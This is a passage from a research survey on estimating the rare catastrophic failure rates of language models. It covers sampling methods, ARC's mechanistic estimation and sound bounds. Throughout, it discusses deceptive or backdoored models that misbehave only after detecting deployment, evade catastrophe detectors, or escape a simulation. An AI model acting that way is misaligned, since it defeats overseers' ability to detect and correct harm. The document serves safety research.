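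- Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) calculates how much each possible token in each position would raise the score of t on average. It makes the most helpful tokens likelier, draws new inputs and repeats the calculation. Because it treats positions separately, it can miss combinations, such as a model that outputs t only when the last two tokens match.
- Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) considers the whole input. It makes q(x) proportional to p(x) × exp(s(x)/T), where s(x) is the score of t on input x. A smaller T concentrates the tests on the highest-scoring inputs. To draw from q, MHIS wanders from one input to another by replacing single tokens, using steps adapted from an attack that searches for jailbreaks.

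The other two methods use activation extrapolation, which doesn't require finding an input that produces t. They run the model on ordinary inputs, fit a distribution to its activations or scores, and calculate how often that distribution would lead to t:

- Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) records how far the score of t falls below the highest score. It fits a bell curve to these gaps and uses the curve to estimate how often the gap would close.
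- Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits the model's final activations into two parts and assumes that they vary independently. It pairs one part from each sample with the other part from every sample, which turns 65,000 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

For example, suppose the model outputs t only when both parts take unusual values, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. If the parts are independent, the probability of t is 10^-8. Each unusual value appears in about 6.5 of the real samples, and probably none has both. But about 6.5 × 6.5 = 43 of the 4.3 billion artificial samples have both, which gives an estimate of 10^-8. If the two values tend to occur together, QLD's estimate is too low.

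Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss, r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. These are the averages over the eight kinds of input, where lower is better:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
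| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The constant guess represents random sampling, which can't distinguish between tokens this rare. Importance sampling did best, followed by QLD, while GLD barely improved on the constant guess. MHIS did better than ITGIS on the larger models, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in those models.

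Even the best estimates were rough. A loss of 1.48 is equivalent to an estimate about 11 times too high or nearly four times too low. The results also varied a lot between kinds of input, with the loss for MHIS on the four-layer model ranging from 0.55 to 2.30.

### Why importance sampling may not be enough

Despite these results, Wu and Hilton doubt that importance sampling is sufficient. It has to find failing inputs, so it is at least as hard as the search in adversarial training. For example, it would miss a backdoor triggered by the factors of RSA-2048.

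One example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled string of 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a given hash is infeasible, so importance sampling would estimate that hash's probability as zero. But someone who understood the model could treat the hash as random and estimate the probability as 2^-256.

The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a shorter account of the same work, also discusses training a model to lower its estimated chance of failure. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, this is essentially adversarial training. But an estimate based on activations could guide training even if nobody had found an input that causes a failure.

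QLD isn't accurate enough for this yet. Given many more samples, it improved but levelled off at a worse loss than the importance-sampling methods, which suggests that its independence assumption is at fault. (The Center's later method, cumulant propagation, belongs to the next section.)

The task was also much simpler than the problems that worry people. Developers could block a single harmful token with a filter, while a real catastrophe would probably involve a long output or a chain of actions. Wu and Hilton point out that failure can be defined in more complicated ways, such as GPT-4 answering "yes" when asked whether the model's code contains a bug.

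### The ranking depends on the scoring

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison with the same models and kinds of input. The importance-sampling methods often gave the rarest tokens an estimate of zero, and the Itakura–Saito loss can't score a zero estimate. Wu and Hilton had dealt with this by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula, ax^c + b, and choosing the constants that gave the lowest loss. Choosing them this way requires the true probabilities, which nobody would have in a real application.

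Parulekar and Liu proposed a loss that can score a zero and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. They also introduced a method called GA-AMLS, which breaks a very unlikely event into a series of more likely steps:

1. Fit a distribution to the model's final activations and draw many samples from it.
2. Keep the samples that bring t closest to having the highest score, and record what fraction they make up.
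3. Replace the others with copies of these, then vary the copies at random without letting them fall back below the new level.
4. Repeat until enough samples produce t, then multiply the fractions together.

If each step keeps a tenth of the samples, eight steps reach a probability of 10^-8.

When the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, GA-AMLS did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the other model. QLD did best when the loss penalized underestimates much more, because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu suggest that overestimates may therefore be preferable in cautious audits. They seem less suitable for detecting deception, since QLD overestimates most when the event is rarest, which would make a harmless model look more like a deceptive one.

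A weakness of GA-AMLS is that the activations it finds may not correspond to any real input. The reference values are also uncertain. A token with a probability of 10^-9 should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the estimate of its probability has a standard error of 48%.

### Failures caused by chance in the output

Language models usually choose each token at random from a list of likely ones, so a model may answer the same prompt safely a million times and then give a harmful answer. Two more methods from 2026 estimate this risk for one prompt at a time.

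In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often. They then sample outputs from the copy and weight each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

These weights can easily become extreme. If the copy makes each token in a 50-token answer 10% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 117 times as likely. Yang and colleagues therefore penalise the copy for differing from the original, and strengthen the penalty when the weights become too uneven.

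They tested the method on 319 events with probabilities as low as 10^-9, using GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion weights. In most cases the event was that a given token appeared somewhere in the output, because they could calculate reliable reference values for this. The table gives results for GPT-2 Small, with the number of samples needed for 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten of the reference value. The last column compares total computation, including the cost of training the copy:

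| Event | Probability | Ordinary samples | Samples from the copy | Ordinary cost ÷ new cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, within 50 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 |
| Three tokens in order, within 10 | 1.25 × 10^-6 | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 |
| Three tokens in any order, within 10 | 3.72 × 10^-6 | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Three common words in order, within 10 | 2.59 × 10^-3 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.02 |

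The training saves an enormous amount of work when the event is very rare, but it takes far more work than it saves when the event is common. The savings also shrink when the event can happen in more complicated ways.

The copy needs a training signal that steers it towards the failure. The signal in these tests was close to ideal, since it could reward the copy for making the target tokens more probable. For an agent that might destroy important data, Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding any delete command, because destroying the data would require one. If the signal misses some of the ways a failure can happen, the copy may rarely produce them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that weights of similar size suggest good coverage but don't prove it.

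*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples from the original model instead of training a copy. The method generates many outputs in parallel and pauses at intervals to concentrate on those that seem most likely to lead to the failure.

Suppose 1,000 partly written stories each have a weight of 0.001, and 10 of them look likely to become toxic. The method replaces those 10 with 500 copies that share their total weight of 0.01, so each copy has a weight of 0.00002. It reduces the other 990 to 500, which share the remaining 0.99. If 100 of the copies become toxic and none of the other stories do, the estimated chance of a toxic story is 100 × 0.00002 = 0.2%. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the stories are grouped, so good grouping only makes it less variable.

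They tried this on a story-writing model with 33 million weights. For one opening, the probability of a toxic continuation was about 1.24 × 10^-5. The best version grouped the stories first by the model's activations and later by a toxicity score. Its average estimate was 1.29 × 10^-5, and it was about 2.2 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. However, its estimates varied by about 2 × 10^-5 from run to run, more than the probability itself. Using only the toxicity score was less than half as efficient as ordinary sampling, because the opening words of a story are a poor guide to how it will end.

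They also tested the method on jailbreaks of larger models, but those failures weren't very rare. For Llama-3.1-8B, the harmful answers had probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%.

Developers can reuse this method's samples if they change their definition of harm. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold for another story, the true probability rose from 4.4 × 10^-5 to 2.9 × 10^-4. Recounting the old samples under the new threshold gave errors of 1–2% for the versions that used activations. Two methods that had steered their samples towards the original definition gave estimates about 60% too low.

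### Forecasting from the worst prompts in a small sample

In a real service, users send different prompts, and the model randomly samples its response to each one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast how the risk of a bad response grows with the number of prompts. They define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that the model responds to it with the bad behaviour. This probability is negligible for most prompts, so they focus on the prompts where it is highest.

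The method takes only the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a small evaluation and transforms them into scores. It then fits a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that reach it, and extends the line to a much larger number of prompts. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample, justifies the straight line for distributions with a certain kind of tail.

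The line implies that −ln p shrinks as a power of n, where p is the elicitation probability of the worst of n prompts. Suppose p is 2 × 10^-9 for the worst of 100 prompts and 5 × 10^-5 for the worst of 10,000. Then −ln p has halved, from about 20 to about 10. If it keeps halving with every hundredfold increase in n, p will be about 0.7% for the worst of a million prompts and 8% for the worst of 100 million. Developers could therefore use an evaluation in which the model never misbehaved to predict that it will misbehave after release. To do so, they would have to measure very small values of p, and Parulekar and Liu suggest that their method could help with this.

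Because the forecast depends on ten numbers, it is sensitive to which prompts happen to be in the evaluation. It also assumes that rarer prompts continue the trend, which is plausible when prompts become gradually more provocative. But a backdoor trigger can make the risk jump from almost zero to almost one, and the ten worst prompts without the trigger may not reveal this.

### Estimates compared with sound bounds

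All of these estimates can be too low without any warning, whereas a sound bound always holds. To calculate one, a program can search the tree of possible answers to a prompt, in which each branch adds a token with a known probability. The total probability of the harmful answers it finds is a lower bound on the probability of harm. The upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of the complete answers it has confirmed to be harmless. If the harmful answers found total 0.001% and the harmless ones 90%, the true probability of harm is between 0.001% and 10%.

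In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) calculate sound lower bounds on the chance of a harmful answer. They use the model's activations to steer the search towards harmful answers, and the bound remains valid even if the steering is poor. Their upper bounds come from random sampling and hold only with 95% confidence.

The lower and upper bounds are very far apart. When a Llama model with 3 billion weights was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, the lower bound at one setting was 4 × 10^-7 and the upper bound was 5.2%, over 100,000 times higher. Across four prompts, the lower bounds never exceeded about 1.3 × 10^-6, while the upper bounds ranged from 3.8% to 28.4%. The upper bounds are loose because each test generated only about 1,000 tokens, or roughly 11 to 95 answers. More answers would tighten them, but only at about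 the rate given by the 3/n rule. The method is therefore much better at proving that a model can cause harm than at showing that it rarely does.

*BEAVER* (2025) describes a verifier that computes sound upper and lower bounds on the chance of failure, again for one prompt at a time. The bounds only get tighter as it explores more of the model's possible answers, so the user can stop at any point.

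Proving a very low upper bound could still take an impractical amount of work. To prove that the chance of harm is below one in a billion, a verifier has to show that answers making up all but a billionth of the total probability are harmless. If the model chooses between two equally likely tokens at each of 100 steps, there are about 10^30 possible answers, and checking a trillion of them would cover less than 10^-18 of the probability. The approach is therefore most promising for short or predictable answers, or where the verifier can show that many answers are harmless at once.

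### What every such number depends on

An estimate or bound applies only to a particular input distribution. In the example of the deceptive model, the failure rate of 10^-12 is a reason for concern, but it doesn't predict how often the model will fail after release. If the model detects from half of the inputs after release that training is over, it will misbehave half the time. Methods that study one prompt have a similar limit, because a low risk for that prompt is little evidence of a low risk for the next one.

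The estimated failure rate also depends on the catastrophe detector. If the detector wrongly flags one harmless output in a million, a model that truly fails at a rate of 10^-9 will appear to fail at about 10^-6, however good the estimation method is. This is why Wu and Hilton say that a search for deception needs a definition of catastrophe so strict that a model couldn't meet it by accident.

In three of their four tests, Nazeri and colleagues used a detector that flagged any answer containing one of three listed terms. It could flag a warning that mentioned a chemical and miss a dangerous recipe that avoided the listed terms. The lower bounds are therefore sound for answers the detector flags, but not necessarily for answers people would consider harmful.

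Missed failures matter more when the model is deceptive. A detector that misses half of all failures at random only halves the estimate. But a deceptive model could choose harmful outputs that the detector misses, and then even a perfect estimation method would return zero.

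## Can the failure rate be calculated from the weights without running the model?

Every method in Wu and Hilton's comparison required running the model on many inputs. The Alignment Research Center hopes to avoid this by calculating the failure rate from the weights, which contain any rule the model has for misbehaving, even one that no test has triggered.

### Passing a distribution through the network

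In *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, the Alignment Research Center first joins the model M to the catastrophe detector C, assuming that C is also a neural network. The combined network outputs 1 if M's answer to an input would be a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, so its average output is the probability of a catastrophe.

Running this network on a list of inputs gives the exact failure rate for that list, which is zero if the list contains no failing input. The Center instead passes a whole distribution of inputs through the network:

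1. Describe the input distribution with a manageable set of numbers.
2. Calculate how the first layer changes the distribution, and describe the result in the same form.
3. Repeat this for every layer.
4. Read off the probability that the final output is 1.

The descriptions have to be approximate because the true distribution soon becomes too complicated to write down. The simplest version treats the activations in every layer as Gaussian, meaning they follow a bell curve. It needs only the mean of each activation and the covariance of each pair, which measures how much the two vary together.

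Most layers take weighted sums of their inputs and then apply a function such as ReLU. Weighted sums of Gaussian values are also Gaussian, so the first step is exact. If the means are μ, the covariances Σ and the weights W, the new means are Wμ and the new covariances are WΣWᵀ. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so its output isn't Gaussian. The method approximates this output with the Gaussian that has the same means and covariances, which is the closest Gaussian as measured by KL divergence.

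For example, suppose the joined network has two independent inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1. It applies ReLU to both, adds the results and reports a catastrophe if the total is above 5.

- After ReLU, each value has a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34.
- The total has a mean of 0.80 and a variance of 0.68, so its standard deviation is 0.83.
- The threshold is 5.1 standard deviations above the mean. A Gaussian value is that high about 1.8 times in ten million.

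The true probability is about 2 in 10,000, more than 1,000 times higher than the Gaussian estimate. ReLU removes the lower half of each bell curve but leaves the upper tail unchanged, so high totals are much more common than under a Gaussian with the same mean and variance. The approximation is much better near the middle of the distribution than in the tail, where catastrophes occur.

Developers could use such estimates to train a model M. They would search for the input means and covariances that give the highest estimated chance of catastrophe, then adjust M's weights to lower it. This is a form of relaxed adversarial training because it uses a distribution to represent failing inputs, so nobody has to find a specific one.

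### What happens when rare features coincide

In the Center's example, the detector flags an action only if its internal representation is too large in 20 directions at once. Suppose that for each direction, M has one feature that makes the representation too large, and that each feature is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, all 20 are active with probability (1/100)^20 = 10^-40.

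If the features aren't independent, the answer can be very different. It is 1% if the same inputs activate all 20, and zero if two of the features are never active together.

Even a slight dependence between features can greatly increase the failure rate. Suppose the model classifies one input in a million as coming from after training, and this activates all 20 features. The failure rate is then at least 10^-6, which is 10^34 times the estimate that assumes independence. But each feature's frequency rises only from 1% to about 1.0001%, and the frequency of any given pair from 0.01% to about 0.0101%. A method that tracks only means and covariances would barely register the change. A deceptive model might well have a common cause like this, so a useful estimator has to detect it.

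The Center also tried describing activations as sums of features that are each active only occasionally. But the usual way to find such features favours those that explain ordinary behaviour, so it could leave out a "lethality" feature that rarely matters. How to correct for this was an open question.

A more basic problem with working layer by layer is that the method discards information about how the network calculated each value. Suppose one layer calculates a complicated yes-or-no function h(x), and the next calculates h(x) again and checks that the two answers match. They always match, but an estimator that can't track how h is calculated treats the answers as two independent coin flips and puts the chance of a match at 50%.

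Choosing which internal states the distribution should include also poses a dilemma. If it includes states that no real input could produce, the estimate may be badly wrong for a network that checks its own calculations, because it would count failures of the check that never happen in reality. If it includes only states that real inputs can produce, it can give a catastrophe a probability above zero only by including a real failing input, which may be impractical to find. This would rule out some reasonable estimates. For example, if there is a 50% chance that exactly one of N inputs fails and a 50% chance that none does, a reasonable estimate of the failure rate is 1/(2N), even if nobody can tell which is true.

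The Center concluded that a better estimator might track summary statistics, such as averages and correlations, without requiring a single distribution to fit them all.

### What "mechanistic" rules out

The Alignment Research Center calls its estimates mechanistic because it deduces them from a network's structure. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by one of the Center's researchers, acknowledges that the word has no clear definition. The working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

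The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the rule with a network whose average output should be 0 according to a simple argument from its structure. Suppose the network has 1,024 possible inputs and outputs 1 on each of the 100 we test. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. Without an explanation of why the other inputs should be similar, a mechanistic estimator would use 1 for the tested inputs and keep the average of 0 for the rest, which gives 100/1,024, or about 0.1. Even if the network always outputs 1, the estimator needs an explanation of why before it can give 1 as the average.

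The rule also applies to parts of the network. If two neurons were correlated in 100 samples, an estimator can't assume that they are correlated in general. This seems to exclude QLD, one of the methods Wu and Hilton compared, because it learns the distribution of activations from samples. An estimator may still choose at random which parts of a network to examine closely, as long as it doesn't assume that the other parts are similar.

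This strictness is meant to help with deceptive alignment. A deceptive model can behave perfectly in a million tests, but a mechanistic estimator does not extrapolate from those results to untested inputs.

Only the estimator would need to be able to use the explanation, so it could be as large as the network and just as hard for people to understand.

### The matching sampling principle

We can't expect to calculate the failure rate exactly for every model. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever its input solves a certain 3-SAT puzzle, the kind of logic puzzle that makes verification hard. Calculating the exact failure rate would require counting the puzzle's solutions, which is believed to be impractical in general. But the calculation is simple if each of the puzzle's conditions involves three different variables and the conditions are independent. Each condition rules out one of the eight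 combinations of its variables' values, so a random input meets all C conditions with probability (7/8)^C, which is about 1.6 in a million for 100 conditions.

This is the correct average for puzzles with randomly chosen conditions. It could be far too low if somebody picked the puzzle because it had many solutions, but anyone who had watched them pick it would know to adjust the estimate. The same reasoning applies to neural networks, whose weights start out random before training changes them.

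The Center's matching sampling principle turns this into the conjecture that, for any type of network, some mechanistic estimator, given suitable advice about the network's structure, is at least as accurate as sampling that uses the same amount of computation. Averaging the outputs for 1/ε² random inputs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. The estimator must do at least as well using about as much computation as those runs would take. With ε = 0.01, for example, it can use about as much computation as 10,000 runs.

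The advice can't be much longer than the list of weights. It also can't simply contain the answer, because the same advice has to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network. Under a more practical version of the principle, a program that monitors training can also produce the advice in about the time training takes. If so, finding the advice would roughly double the compute needed for training.

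The argument for the principle is that every surprising result has an explanation. Suppose a simple analysis predicts that a circuit with 100 yes-or-no inputs outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. Detecting the difference by sampling would take about 10,000 runs. If the outputs for all 2^100 input combinations were independent, the difference would be too large to be chance, so something about the circuit must cause it. Perhaps only the first 10 inputs affect the output, and the output is 1 for slightly under half of their 1,024 combinations. If the advice says that only those 10 inputs matter, the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer.

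An estimator that only matched sampling could not measure very rare failures. But the Center expects an estimator that never does worse than sampling to do much better on highly structured networks. For example, suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knew the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately, using about three million samples in total, and multiply the results to get 10^-18. Observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10^18 samples.

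The principle remains unproved, and a stronger version of it is false. Under the stronger version, a mechanistic estimator can always beat sampling by at least a small margin that grows with the amount of computation. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports that this is true for several problems, including random logic puzzles, but that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general claim. The counterexample doesn't affect the original principle, which requires only that a mechanistic estimator match sampling.

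### Wide random networks

The best evidence for the principle comes from untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated each output's average over Gaussian inputs for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. MLPs are simple networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next.

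Their method, cumulant propagation, extends the Gaussian approach. Cumulants are statistics that describe a distribution in increasing detail. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third order and above are zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian.

In the example with two ReLU units, the third cumulant of the total is about 0.65, which reflects the long upper tail. A standard correction based on this cumulant raises the estimated chance of catastrophe from 0.18 in a million to about 5 in a million, which is still about 40 times too low.

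Cumulant propagation works as follows:

1. Choose the highest order, K, to track.
2. Start with the cumulants of the inputs.
3. At each weighted sum, use the weights to calculate the new cumulants.
4. At each ReLU, approximate the function with a polynomial and use that to estimate the new cumulants.
5. At the end, read off the first cumulant, which is the estimated average output.

Width makes the estimate more accurate because each unit sums many small contributions, which makes its input nearly Gaussian. For a network with n units per layer, tracking cumulants up to order K gives a squared error proportional to 1/n^K when n is large. At a width of 256, each additional order should make the squared error about 256 times smaller, though it takes much more computation.

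The Center introduced cumulant propagation in 2022. Some cumulants involve the same unit more than once, and approximating these with a simple polynomial leaves an error that doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues calculated those terms more carefully and added another correction. When they removed both changes, extra width no longer reduced the error.

For a fixed number of layers, sampling needs about 1/ε² runs of about n² operations each to reach a squared error of order ε², so it takes time of order n²/ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best method takes time of order n/ε², which is faster by a factor of n. The proof requires polynomial activation functions and an ε of at most about 1/n.

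They also tested ReLU networks of width 256. With two hidden layers, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four layers, they were usually 10 to 100 times as efficient, and in some cases reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the operations. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. These figures are based on the number of arithmetic operations. The method often took longer to run than sampling because nobody had optimised the code.

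The results on rare events matter most for safety. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of the network so that the average output was the probability of a value above 3. They gave their method about as much computation as 5,695 random samples would need. With that many samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below about 1 in 5,695. The new method had a relative error under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower, about 1 in 570,000, and it beat the alternatives they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower.

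It estimated the probability of events that a set of tests using the same amount of computation would almost certainly have missed. But each event was a single number crossing a threshold in a random network, which is much simpler than a harmful plan in a trained one.

Similar methods work on some other random problems. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) describes estimates that are competitive with sampling for random 3-SAT puzzles and for the volume of the region where many random half-spaces overlap.

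### Training on the estimates

A small change in the weights produces a small change in the estimate, so developers can train a network on the estimate itself. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) explains that if the estimate included the probability of a rare, dangerous event, this could push the model away from that event even if it had never happened in training.

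Wu and colleagues trained a small "student" network with eight units per layer to imitate a random "teacher" network with 16, using an estimate of the average difference between their outputs. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training with a similar amount of computation. They suspect that the estimates became less reliable as training made the student's weights less random.

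The trial included no rare, dangerous event, so the possible safety benefit is untested. Developers might accept somewhat slower training for a model that reliably avoided disasters, but they would need estimates that stay accurate throughout training.

### Deeper networks

Errors can also build up from layer to layer. In 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offered outsiders at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimation methods for random networks. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, but the Center strongly expected the best ones to be mechanistic.

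The first full phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 units each. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a participant's survey of the published entries, reports that the gain from tracking third-order cumulants fell from a factor of 46 with four layers to 1.3 with 32. At 32 layers, a version that tracked only the first two orders had a squared error about 40 times that of plain sampling, and tracking the fourth order ran out of memory even with 122 gigabytes. In these networks, an error in the estimated mean stays the same size as it passes through a layer, so the errors from all 32 layers accumulate.

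The best published entries relied on improved sampling or on carefully chosen sets of inputs. Calculation still helped when combined with sampling. One team used calculated averages from the sixth layer to correct for random variation in its samples, which made its estimates about 2.4 times as efficient. But the contestants at the top of the leaderboard hadn't published their methods, so the survey can't show which methods work best.

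According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the second phase used wider, shallower networks than the first, with 16 layers of 1,024 units each. By September, at least one entry that tracked third-order cumulants was close to the best accuracy on the public leaderboard.

This fits a conjecture by Wu and colleagues that the squared error depends on the number of layers divided by the width. That ratio was 1/8 in the first phase and 1/64 in the second. It is also 1/64 for four layers at a width of 256, where cumulant propagation did well. Depth may therefore be less of a problem for very wide networks, but the comparison is rough and applies only to random weights.

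### Trained networks

Training makes the problem harder because it can create specific, complicated relationships between units, such as the common cause that activates 20 features at once. Capturing it directly could require 20th-order cumulants. Each has 20 places for units, and a layer with 256 units gives about 10^48 ways to fill them. Nobody could calculate all these cumulants, so the estimator needs advice about which ones matter.

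Even tiny trained networks are difficult. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks. The Center concentrated on a group that reads a list of numbers one at a time and reports the position of the second largest:

| Weights | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | How well the Center could estimate the accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
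| 10 | 2 | Almost 100% | Far more efficiently than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | About as efficiently as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Not as efficiently as sampling |

For the smallest network, the researchers divided the possible inputs into six regions and checked how the network behaved in each. They found it fails only when the two numbers are almost equal, and calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to estimate the rate as accurately. But the number of regions grows exponentially as the calculation gets longer, so the approach isn't feasible for the largest of the three networks.

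The researchers looked for neurons in the trained network whose function they could recognise. One neuron roughly tracks the largest number seen before the latest one, and a few others track the largest number seen, ignoring one of the recent ones. The researchers used this idea to design by hand a larger network that is 99% accurate. But they couldn't explain most of the trained network's other neurons, or use what they had learned to estimate its accuracy well.

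They published the 432-weight network as a challenge. One reader found that the activations of several neurons depend in a simple way on the largest and second-largest numbers so far and on how long ago the largest appeared. The reader could only partly explain how the weights produce this pattern, and hadn't studied the other ten neurons. When the Center announced the contest for random networks, it still described estimation for trained networks as challenging, even for tiny models. No solution to the 432-weight network seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

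The largest open language models have about two billion times as many weights as this 432-weight network. That comparison may make the approach look less promising than it is, because the Center did much of this analysis by hand and wants an automatic method. But no automatic method has yet matched sampling even on this small network, and the Center says one that did would be a major breakthrough.

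### The plan and its missing parts

The Center's full plan is to watch a model during training, record new structure as it forms, and turn that record into advice for an estimator. The estimator would then calculate the probability of catastrophe, and the developers would train the model to lower that probability. The plan records structure during training because it might be impractical to find by inspecting the finished weights.

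*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* is frank about how much is missing:

| Part of the plan | State in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mechanistic estimators | Good results for some random networks and other random problems |
| Turning structure into advice | Many "half-baked thoughts" and no non-trivial problem fully understood |
| Handling real-world inputs | Very little work so far, but now a series of specific technical questions |
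| Deciding what behaviour to aim for | The most neglected part |
| Detecting outputs that look good for the wrong reasons | Mostly on hold, and nobody has stated the idea as a precise conjecture |

The second row is the most serious gap, because without advice the estimators can't handle trained networks. One idea is to describe the weights as a typical random draw from a more structured distribution, which would let researchers adapt their methods for random networks. For a game-playing network such as AlphaZero, which learned only by playing against itself, the rules of the game, the training program and a random seed in principle describe the whole network. But recovering the weights from them takes as long as training did, so the advice might also need longer descriptions that are faster to use. The author says continued failure on simple test cases would be a "huge red flag".

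No formula gives the probability of every question people might ask, so the plan allows developers to learn the distribution of real-world inputs from samples. They would then use only mechanistic methods to work out how the model responds to that distribution. Sampling is allowed for the inputs but not the responses because training may have shaped the model, unlike the world, to fool its developers. This seems reasonable for ordinary requests, but less so where attackers choose the inputs. It also doesn't solve distribution shift, because a model may predict a future opportunity to cause harm that its developers haven't thought of. The Center hopes that an estimator could use the model's own knowledge about such inputs.

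The last row concerns deceptive models that choose harmful actions the detector misses. The Center wants to distinguish actions that look safe because they are safe from harmful actions that the model designed to look safe, but it doesn't yet know how.

Paul Christiano returned to lead the Center in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes its work as two bets. The first is that every surprising result of a computation has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour by training, and he gives this less than a 50% chance. He gives the Center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance this will become clear within 6 to 12 months.

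## Can a learning agent be designed so that a guarantee follows?

The methods so far start with a trained system and try to find, rule out or measure its failures. Another approach is to prove a theorem about the learning procedure. If the theorem's assumptions hold, any system the procedure produces has the stated property, so nobody has to inspect the network afterwards.

Guarantees are difficult because learning usually involves making mistakes. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that most learning algorithms with formal guarantees assume that any mistake is recoverable, and essentially try every possible behaviour. For example, a car that learned this way would have to drive off a cliff before it could learn to avoid doing so.

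### Choosing among options when some are disastrous

The simplest model of learning by trial and error is the bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A player faces several machines, called arms, and can learn which pays best only by trying them. *Online Learning 2*, a post that describes an idea of the researcher Jessica Taylor's, adds disasters to this model. The arms might be ten candidate policies for an engineering assistant. On each input, an arm earns a reward R between 0 and 1 and has a probability C of causing a catastrophe. The learner wants the arm with the highest average value of

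R − C/τ

where τ is the risk tolerance. If τ is 10^-20, one catastrophe cancels out 10^20 perfect rewards.

This huge penalty makes the usual guarantees useless, because the number of trials they require grows with the range of possible payoffs. The post therefore assumes a separate exploration phase, in which catastrophic choices do no harm because they happen in a simulation or go to human overseers for evaluation. The learner then commits to one arm. Two changes keep the number of trials manageable:

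- The learner draws some of its test inputs from a guess about where each arm is dangerous. The guess must contain a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives every dangerous input at least some known fraction, 1/a, of its true share of the danger.
- The learner caps the penalty. The post assumes that at least one arm carries no risk, so the best payoff can't be below 0. Any arm with an average penalty above 1 is already worse than that, and the learner doesn't need to know whether the penalty is 10 or 10^15.

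With high probability, the learner finds a nearly optimal arm after a number of trials that depends on a but not on 1/τ. If an arm is disastrous on one request in a billion, and the guess raises the share of dangerous requests to one in 1,000, then about 3,000 trials give a 95% chance of including a dangerous request. With random requests, the same chance would take about three billion trials.

Like importance sampling, this method can miss any danger that the guess leaves out. According to the post, a guess with a grain of truth for every arm may be very hard to find, and the exploration phase is no longer safe if the AI system can escape from the simulation.

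A follow-up paper drops the separate phase and lets an adversary choose the inputs. At each step, the learner picks an arm and decides at random whether to check it. If it checks, it sees the arm's reward and risk but earns nothing, as when an overseer reviews a proposed action instead of letting it go ahead. If it doesn't check, the action goes ahead and the learner gets no feedback.

The learner should check riskier arms more often. The ideal probability of a check is C/(zτ), up to a maximum of 1, where C is the arm's risk and z is the cap on the penalty. With τ = 10^-20 and z = 10, the learner should check half the time when the risk is 5 × 10^-20, and always when it is 10^-19 or more.

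Over T steps, the number of checks and the shortfall from the best single arm both grow no faster than about T^(5/6), however small τ is. The share of steps that need a check therefore approaches zero, but according to this bound, reducing it tenfold takes a million times as many steps.

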